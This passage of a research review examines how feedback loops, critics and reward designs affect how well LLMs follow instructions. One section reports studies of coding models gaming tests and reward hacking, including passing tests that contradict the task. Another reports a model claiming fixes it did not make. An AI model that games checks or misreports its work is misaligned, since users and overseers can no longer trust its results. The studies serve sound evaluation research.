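Zhang and colleagues tested how much a faulty tool matters by adding either a random error or a fixed number to every count from their own counters. They used 600 instructions with a word limit and 600 with a sentence limit. The small, medium and large errors were 5, 10 and 20 words, or 1, 2 and 4 sentences; for the random errors, these are standard deviations. The table shows the share of final answers that met the limit.

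| Limit and type of error | Accurate counter | Small error | Medium error | Large error | Single draft, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, random | 88.0% | 87.2% | 82.8% | 81.5% | 68.2% |
| Words, fixed | 88.0% | 87.2% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 68.2% |
| Sentences, random | 74.5% | 68.2% | 62.5% | 60.5% | 56.3% |
| Sentences, fixed | 74.5% | 64.7% | 58.7% | 56.5% | 56.3% |

With the largest random error, the loop kept about two-thirds of its gain on word limits but less than a quarter on sentence limits. The word limits ranged from 10 to 100, so a draft that was far too long usually still measured as too long. The sentence limits were only three to five, so an error of four was about as large as the limits themselves.

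Adding a fixed error of four to every sentence count removed almost the whole gain, probably because Divide-Verify-Refine discards any revision that fails its check. With this error, every text appears to have at least five sentences, so the counter passes every draft on "at least three" and fails every draft on "less than five". The first draft's length therefore stays the same in both cases.

A broken counter reduced compliance with the instruction as a whole by less, because the other tools still worked. On instructions with sentence limits, the all-pass rate was 42.8% with an accurate counter, 31.3% with a counter that was always off by four, and 10.2% for a single draft.

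### Weak critics and strong ones

Checking the requirements in real requests often takes a model, whose mistakes are less predictable than those of a miscalibrated counter. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* compared critics of different quality. Mistral-7B answered 302 instructions from real users and the instructions in IFEval, revising each answer up to ten times. In the results below, every critic used a human-verified list of requirements, so only the quality of the checking varied.

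| Critic | All-pass rate, real requests | All-pass rate, IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B itself | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B trained on GPT-4-Turbo's judgements | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4 | – | 68.2% |
| The benchmark's own judge | 93.7% | 80.4% |

The trained critic was still poor at finding unmet requirements, with an F1 score of 39.5% against 65.5% for GPT-4-Turbo, yet it raised the all-pass rate by about five points on both sets. The last row is an upper limit because the same judge supplied the feedback and marked the final answers. All the scores are slightly inflated because each comes from the number of rounds that worked best.

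A weak critic did not help every model. With the trained critic, Vicuna-7B's rate on real requests went from 57.6% to 57.0%, while the benchmark's own judge raised it to 91.7%. The paper attributes this to weak critics sending good answers back for revision and letting bad ones through.

Extra rounds give a lenient critic more chances to accept a wrong answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images for five rounds, feeding each verdict and its explanation into the next attempt. By the fifth round, 75.9% to 98.5% of the runs that began with a wrong answer had received at least one false acceptance, depending on the model. If the rounds were independent, a false acceptance rate of only 25% to 57% per round would produce these totals. Accuracy fell for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points.

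Stronger models may depend more on the critic's verdict than on its advice. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) had models edit the code behind drawings, a task that has no sound checker. Their best critic reached an F1 score of 0.815. With feedback, Qwen3-VL-30B made 11 to 20 more perfect edits, while Gemini 3 Flash made only five more. Gemini gained more from accurate verdicts, which kept the editing loop from stopping too early.

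### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm should do more harm when it names a requirement than when it only triggers another attempt. Suppose a draft has the required four bullets, but the checker counts only two. If the system just requests a new answer, the next draft is as likely as any other to have four bullets. If the system reports that two bullets are missing, a model that follows this feedback will add two more and make a correct answer wrong. The checker may then count four and accept it.

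The nearest test gives this reasoning little support. In an additional experiment, *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* reduced the critic's report to a verdict and had Mistral-7B write a new answer each time. When Mistral acted as its own weak critic with the verified list of requirements, naming the failures scored higher than giving a verdict, at 78.5% against 76.5% on real requests and 62.3% against 59.5% on IFEval. With a list Mistral wrote itself, verdicts were one point ahead on real requests and the two were almost equal on IFEval. The new answers also used different prompts and sampling settings. More importantly, the experiment mixed false alarms with correct reports, so the benefit of the correct ones could have hidden the harm from the false ones.

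The balance between them depends on how often the model is right to begin with. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes a critic's ability to judge answers from the usefulness of its advice. It describes the advice with two probabilities: p_cw, that a revision makes a wrong answer right, and p_cc, that a right answer stays right. Let a be the share of drafts that are right, d the share of wrong drafts the critic catches, and f the share of right drafts it rejects. One round of revision then changes accuracy by:

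$$(1-a)\,d\,p_{cw}-a\,f\,(1-p_{cc})$$

Suppose a critic rejects 80% of wrong drafts and 15% of right ones, and revision fixes 40% of the rejected wrong drafts but breaks half of the rejected right ones. A model that is right half the time gains about 12 percentage points in accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time loses about 4, because so few of its drafts are wrong that revision breaks more than it fixes.

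### Missing requirements and narrow definitions

A loop does little for requirements its checks leave out, as Lee and colleagues found with half-length checklists. The quality of the list also affected the results in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*. When the trained critic used the verified list, the all-pass rate on IFEval was 64.9%. When it used Mistral's own list, the rate was 60.8%, barely above the 60.1% without a critic.

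Yuan's fixed rules missed some requests in unfamiliar wording, and the scores can hide such gaps. An answer counts as a full pass if it meets every requirement the rules found. The rules found none for 25 of the 329 prompts, so every answer to those prompts passed automatically.

A check can include a requirement but define it too narrowly. Yuan's checker first counted a model's pleasantries and repeated sentences towards the required length. When Yuan excluded them, the number of rewritten answers that met the length fell from 62 to 55, out of 72 prompts that set one. In one case the model wrote that its text exceeded the required 501 characters, but the body had 438.

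### How a faulty checker distorts the results

When the same checker drives the loop and scores it, its mistakes affect both. Yuan rewrote the checker after an audit found that only 30 of 94 "violated" verdicts about structure were correct. The new version was right about 173 of 176 audited verdicts, compared with 114 for the old one. This comparison overstates the new version's accuracy, because the same items had guided the corrections.

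Yuan then rescored the same answers with the new checker. The system had added 58 to 88 passing answers under the old checker, depending on the model and setup, and 34 to 66 under the new one. The first drafts were better than the old checker had indicated. After Yuan also corrected the length control's counting and generated new answers, the gain was 52 to 92.

The main conclusion held after these changes, but one comparison between repair methods did not. Researchers who report a loop's success using its own checker therefore need a separate audit of that checker.

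### Repairs that spoil the answer

Yuan's standard repair listed the failed requirements and had the model rewrite the whole answer. This added 43% to 66% (about 8 to 22 seconds) to the generation time per answer and also damaged the content. Claude and GPT judged whether each answer was usable, without knowing which method had produced it. The table shows how often each kind of repair turned a usable answer into an unusable one, in samples of 60 answers that had triggered a repair.

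| Model and judge | Usable before repair | Spoiled by full rewrite | Spoiled by local patch | Spoiled by conservative repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Claude | 42 | 22 (52%) | 19 (45%) | 9 (21%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPT | 23 | 18 (78%) | 15 (65%) | 6 (26%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Claude | 49 | 33 (67%) | 26 (53%) | 12 (24%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPT | 32 | 20 (63%) | 13 (41%) | 9 (28%) |

The repairs rarely made unusable answers usable, and no method did so for more than three answers in any of the four samples. The two judges agreed only moderately, but both found the same order of damage.

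A local patch changes only the part of the answer that failed. If the system cannot find that part, it rewrites the whole answer. The conservative method tries mechanical fixes and then a local patch. It keeps the result only if the answer meets every requirement, and otherwise returns the original. This method did the least damage but repaired less. The original answers met the length requirement on 12 of the 72 prompts that had one, compared with 40 for the conservative method, 55 for full rewrites and 60 for local patches.

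It is unclear whether local patches are better overall. Yuan counted an answer as a success if it was usable and met every requirement. By Claude's judgements, only the patch succeeded on 17 prompts and only the other method on 6 under the old checker (p = 0.035). The counts were 15 and 6 with the new checker (p = 0.078), and 8 and 5 after the length-control fix (p = 0.58). GPT's judgements favoured the patch each time, but Yuan had decided in advance to require a significant result from Claude's as well.

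Giving the model a precise list of faults did not guarantee that it fixed them. Yuan told a 7B model what was wrong, asked it to change only those items, and had it report on each one. The model reported 25 items as fixed, but only seven of them were. In 13 of its 27 replies, it returned the report and left out the answer.

Other tests found less damage, though they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues found that readability, coherence and a measure of fluency stayed about the same after repair, but repair can remove content the user wanted and still leave the text fluent. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* used a model judge to compare answers before and after revision. With the strongest critic, revised answers to real requests won 33.3% of comparisons and lost 22.2%, but on IFEval they won 20.4% and lost 30.6%. The paper attributes the losses to IFEval's harder and sometimes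 unachievable requirements.

Better models may also spoil text in less noticeable ways. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when the prompt asked only for grammar edits. In the repeated editing tests of *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), deleted content accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by two weaker models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Most of the rest was altered content, which a word counter or keyword check would miss.

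### Requests that no answer can meet

If two requirements conflict, or the system has misread one, the critic may keep asking for something impossible. In Yuan's experiments, the reasoning model returned three empty answers after looping in its private reasoning until it ran out of tokens. All three involved requirements that were hard to meet, contradictory or misread. Three cases without a control group show only that this can happen. Yuan's rules can detect many conflicts in advance, but the system does not yet use them to ask the user which requirement to drop.

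Repetition alone does not prove that a request is impossible. Jiang and colleagues used tasks with known solutions and fully accurate feedback, yet in failed runs the models often repeated an earlier draft word for word. When they removed the earlier conversation and kept only the current draft and the feedback on it, some models escaped the repetition more often, but their final success rate did not reliably rise.

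### Passing the tests without doing the task

Programming tests cover only a few of the cases a program should handle, so a model can use the details of a failed test to pass that test without solving the problem.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured how often repairs that pass a model-written test fail the benchmark's hidden tests. For each of 449 real software issues, a model wrote both a repair and a test from the issue's description. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repairs that passed the model-written test, 21.8% failed the hidden tests. After up to 15 rounds of revision, the share rose to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, it rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

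The rise does not prove that feedback caused the narrow repairs, because the revised cases were the ones the model had already failed, and were probably harder. Some of the generated tests may also have been wrong. The researchers then varied what the model could see during revision. This table shows how many of the repairs that newly passed the generated test still failed the hidden ones:

| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
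|---|---|---|
| The test and other details | 14 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
| Other details only | 13 of 18 | 12 of 17 |
| Pass or fail only | 8 of 14 | 11 of 16 |

Reducing the message to a verdict gave no clear protection and produced fewer real solutions (six instead of eight for Claude, and five instead of nine for GPT-4o). These samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

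In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task and told the models to follow the task, so any program that passed had to violate the instructions. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of altered software issues and 76% of another, but only 2.9% of a set of altered short programming problems. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on the original issues and from 33% to 38% on the altered ones.

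Hiding the tests brought the second figure close to zero but also lowered performance on the original issues. Letting the model stop and flag the task for a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. On one set of short problems, replacing a loose prompt with one that told the model to stop and explain any faulty test reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

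Faulty tests seem to cause much of the gaming by coding agents. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three agents on 145 clear problems and nine whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The agents unambiguously gamed the tests in 5 of 435 attempts at the clear problems and 9 of 27 attempts at the faulty ones. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large. When a correct program cannot pass, a loop that requires a pass rewards gaming the tests over solving the problem.

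### Held-out checks

The standard response is for the developer to withhold some tests from both the model and the critic's feedback, and to use them only to judge the finished program. Ahmed and colleagues used hidden tests this way and found failures that the visible tests had missed.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 large programming tasks. Visible tests checked each feature alone, while held-out tests combined features in ways the written specification already required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests. The largest gaps (90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gaps and sometimes widened them.

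Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", but found that deliberate exploits were rare. Failures more often came from features that worked separately but not together, which can also happen when a model does its best on a hard task. Adding tests that combine features to the visible set cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but raised it by 25 points on a compiler task. A more complete check helps more when the model lacks information than when it lacks ability.

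Held-out tests can also give wrong results. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, some honest programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, while three of Claude's incomplete solutions passed every test. A model judge that read the code did well on the clear problems, and the held-out tests added little to its judgments. But the experiment had only 12 confirmed cases, too few to establish how reliable the judge is.

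The held-out results also shouldn't be used to choose between drafts. If a program keeps whichever draft scores best on a set of tests, the final version will tend to fit those tests better than the task, even if the model never sees them. In one *SpecBench* run that selected on visible tests, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search replaced it with a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

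## Does naming the failure also help in training?

A message about two missing bullet points fixes one answer, but the same model can make the same mistake on the next request. Developers can also use feedback to change the model itself, or the standing prompt it receives with every request, so that its first drafts improve. Tayal and colleagues treat whether the effect lasts beyond one answer as the main difference between kinds of written feedback. They also rank training methods by how much of the critique they use, from training on its full text to reducing it to a single number.

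Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on answers that a program can check, uses a numerical score. A named failure can be turned into a score that gives partial credit for the requirements an answer met, or it can be used as text that the model learns from.

### Turning six results into one reward

Most of the studies here build on an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same instruction, and a checker gives each one a reward. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push for answer i, called its advantage, is:

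$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Some versions leave out the division.

Suppose the model writes four answers to an instruction with six requirements, and none of them meets all six:

| Requirements met | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Partial-credit reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
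| 2 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −1.34 |
| 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 4 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 5 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | +1.34 |

With an all-or-nothing reward, all four answers get the same score, so the model learns nothing from this instruction. Partial credit still ranks them. Groups in which every answer fails are common when the model is weak or the list of requirements is long. Mistral-7B meets all the requirements 6.3% of the time when there are six, and at that rate eight independent drafts would all fail about 59% of the time.

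Partial credit still doesn't show which requirement an answer missed, though. An answer that misses only the word limit scores 0.83, as does one that misses only a keyword, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, including the parts that were fine. If all four answers meet exactly four requirements, their rewards are equal and there is again no training signal.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes the partial-credit reward as ambiguous. It instead deletes the requirements named as unmet from the instruction, so an answer that met five of six requirements becomes a correct answer to an instruction with five. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) starts with few requirements and adds more as training goes on. Training on the full lists from the start made rewards sparser, and the model learned less.

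### Does partial credit train better models?

The all-or-nothing reward did better in the most direct comparison. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick with a model judge that checked each requirement separately. They varied only how they turned the judge's results into a reward. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model met every requirement.

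| Training reward | Single-turn instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Partial credit | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |

He and colleagues may have swapped two figures in the partial-credit row. It has the best score for earlier turns but a single-turn score well below the untrained model's, whereas models do better on single-turn instructions in all the paper's other results. A swap would not change the row's average. He and colleagues also tried an equal mix of both rewards and report an average of 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%.

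He and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. A partial-credit reward adds up several judgements from an imperfect judge, which may make it noisier. It also rewards the model for meeting only some of the requirements. A model that always meets five of six requirements gets the same average partial credit as one that alternates between six and four, so training doesn't favour the second. An all-or-nothing reward gives the first model 0 and the second an average of 0.5. With partial credit, a model can also keep getting credit for five easy requirements and never learn a hard sixth.

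Llama 4 Maverick already passed about half the time, so it probably produced few groups in which every answer failed. Partial credit should help most in those groups, so a weaker model might have given a different result.

Two 2026 studies show that partial credit can raise the all-pass rate, but neither compares it with an all-or-nothing reward. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first taught models to prefer answers that met requirements about meaning, such as tone. They then used reinforcement learning on requirements that code can check, with the share met as the reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, this second stage raised the all-pass rate from 79.4% to 87.0% on IFEval and from 38.4% to 44.2% on IFBench, a harder set with unfamiliar requirements. The IFBench figure is more reliable because Hong and colleagues used IFEval to decide which version of the model to keep. They leave for future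 work a stricter reward that multiplies the results instead of averaging them.

Hong and colleagues also compare their system with a method that rewards answers using a checklist written for each instruction, which Viswanathan and colleagues proposed in 2025. It combines scores from a model judge and from programs. The same Qwen model trained this way has a published all-pass rate of 72.6% on IFEval, compared with 69.4% before training in Hong and colleagues' own test. The two methods used different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which reward works better.

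Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues tackled the ties that remain under partial credit. Their method, MDP-GRPO, makes the answers in a group more varied by sampling some cautiously and others more randomly. It also compares each answer with a fixed standard as well as with the group. For an instruction with C requirements, the second comparison is:

$$\delta_i=2\sqrt{C}\,(r_i-0.5)$$

If every answer meets four of six requirements, the ordinary advantage is zero, but δ is about +0.82 for each answer. If every answer meets only two, δ is about −0.82. The method then caps large adjustments and penalises poor answers more than it rewards good ones.

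On 500 test prompts with up to six requirements, ordinary GRPO with partial credit raised Gemma-2-2B's all-pass rate from 18.8% to 29.0%, and adding the fixed standard and the caps raised it to 33.4%. For Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary GRPO raised the rate from 20.8% to 24.8%, and the additions raised it only to 25.4%. The gains came mainly on format, punctuation and length requirements, and the models improved little at answering in a particular language. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues explain this by saying that rewards correct carelessness better than they add knowledge. This is a simpler explanation than a model collecting easy credit, which would also fit the pattern.

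Some developers still choose the strict reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model, uses 14,000 instructions with two to six requirements each. A program checks every requirement separately, but the model earns a reward only if it meets them all.

### Learning from a written critique

Critique-GRPO keeps the all-or-nothing reward and uses text to fill the groups that would otherwise teach nothing. Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues designed it for mathematics and science questions, where an answer is simply right or wrong. Training on each question has three steps:

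1. The model writes several answers. A reward system marks each one right or wrong and attaches a critique.
2. If every answer is wrong, the model rewrites them, with the question, its earlier answer and the critique in view. The system adds a few of the rewrites to the group, choosing correct ones first.
3. The model trains on the originals and the rewrites together. For the rewrites, the algorithm gives extra weight to tokens the model would have been unlikely to choose.

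In the third step, the algorithm calculates the probability of a rewrite given only the question. The model therefore learns to produce the better answer without a critique.

Before training any model this way, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the critiques could help a model solve questions it had repeatedly failed. A version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When told only that its solution was incorrect, it fixed at least one answer on 7.1% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.9%). With a step-by-step critique from another model, it fixed at least one answer on 55.4%.

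The differences after training were much smaller. These are average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward only (better of two versions) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" and the correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
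| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The last three rows use the same algorithm, so comparing them isolates the effect of the message. Explaining the error added 2.5 points over a bare verdict for one model and 2.2 for the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, 1.8 of those points come from about five problems in two small competition sets. GPT-4o wrote the critiques, but its greater knowledge does not seem to explain the gain. Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher, 48.0%, with critiques from a 7B model trained to write them, and Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with its own critiques.

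Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B. Including a randomly chosen rewrite raised the average by 0.6 points, choosing correct rewrites added another 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens in those rewrites added 3.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from the weighting, though without the critiques the algorithm would have had far fewer correct rewrites to learn from.

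### Using feedback to grade each token

A correct rewrite does not show which part of the original was wrong. Self-distillation addresses this by having one model act as both student and teacher. The student answers the question. The teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its input, and it grades the student's existing answer instead of writing a new one. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, define the advantage of the token at position t as:

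$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The top line is the probability of the token y_t given the question x, the feedback f and the earlier tokens. The bottom line is its probability without the feedback. If the feedback makes a token less likely, training discourages that token and can leave the rest of the answer alone.

In one example, a model is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it writes a range that ends at n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With that sentence in its input, the model's probabilities fall at only a few tokens, around the mistake. The model could infer the location of the mistake without being told.

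Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems, with feedback that included the type of error, the line and the input that caused it. The model solved 48.8% of the problems, compared with 41.2% when trained with an improved version of GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Besides the error report, the teacher also saw a correct solution whenever another attempt had produced one. On science questions and tool use, training with such solutions but no error reports raised accuracy from 66.6% to 70.2%. So some of the programming gain probably comes from grading each token, whatever the feedback contains.

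Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, varied what the teacher saw. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 282 mathematics problems and tested it on 30, with 12 attempts at each:

| What the training used | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Self-distillation with a correct solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
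| Self-distillation with a critique of each step | 35.8% | 56.7% |

A correct solution contains everything the model needs, but it may use different notation or a different method from the student's answer. When it does, the teacher lowers the probability of nearly every token in that answer, even where the reasoning was right. The critique avoided this by copying the correct steps word for word and changing only the faulty ones. A critic that wrote "This step is correct" without copying the step caused the same problem as the full solution.

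The experiment is small. The critique and the solution differ by four problems in the last column, and Kara and Ersoy chose the best version of each model using the same 30 test problems. The critic was a much larger model and could see the correct solution. The first row also uses a different algorithm, so only the other two rows allow a direct comparison of messages.

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the teacher in self-distillation depends on the model's existing ability to interpret the feedback. Revision loops have the same limit. If a self-distilling model cannot tell what an error message implies, it will grade the wrong tokens. This may be why Hübotter and colleagues found larger gains with larger models. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a revised answer after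 the feedback and then trains it to give that kind of answer on the first attempt.

### Rewriting a standing prompt

Developers can also leave the model as it is and change its instructions. In GEPA, a method by Agrawal and colleagues, a language model reads records of another model's attempts, along with written feedback, and proposes a better prompt. The system keeps several candidate prompts so that one that does well on unusual cases isn't discarded for having a lower average score.

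A standing prompt has to work for requests nobody has seen yet, so naming one failure is of limited use. An instruction to write exactly four bullet points would be wrong for most other users. The model rewriting the prompt has to turn the failure into a general rule, such as counting the items before finishing.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine ways of choosing the evidence for such rewriting, using a search similar to GEPA's. Qwen3.5-9B did the tasks and also rewrote the prompts, over 20 rounds. These are some of the results on new questions:

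| What the rewriting model saw | Average, five sets of tasks | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no rewriting | 45.9% | 30.0% |
| Failures only | 53.9% | 32.3% |
| Failures and successes, balanced | 53.4% | 36.2% |
| No examples | 47.3% | 29.5% |
| No examples, but new prompts tested on some | 50.4% | 36.5% |

Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but most of it came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four sets, the average gain was about 1.5 points.

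IFBench, which scores the share of requirements met, has the instructions most like those used in the rest of this field. On IFBench, a rewriting model that saw no examples did as well as any other, as long as the system checked its prompts on a few examples before accepting them. Without that check, the new prompt did no better than the original. As with resampling, most of the benefit seems to come from selection. However, the evaluation used only 100 instructions, and Zhou and Cheng varied which examples the model saw, not how precisely the feedback described each failure.

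### Training on repaired answers

Xianren Zhang and colleagues used the critic loop from Divide-Verify-Refine to produce training data. They paired a model's original answers with the versions it had repaired using the tools' messages. They kept a pair only if the share of requirements met differed by more than 0.4. With six requirements, that means a difference of at least three. They then applied direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

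They tested the trained models on single drafts, with no tools and no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the all-pass rate:

| Requirements | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 85.0% | 62.5% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 23.8% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 12.9% | 6.3% | 17.0% |

The trained models kept part of the loop's benefit without the tools, and the training required no human-written answers or stronger model. But the starting rates were low because the prompts had no examples. Worked examples alone had given the untrained Llama-3.1-8B a rate of 25.3% at six requirements, higher than the trained model's rate without examples.

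The training pairs contain no feedback messages, so the models never learned directly from the name of a failure, although the named and detailed feedback helped produce the better answers. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on pairs made by resampling, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed beyond selecting good answers.
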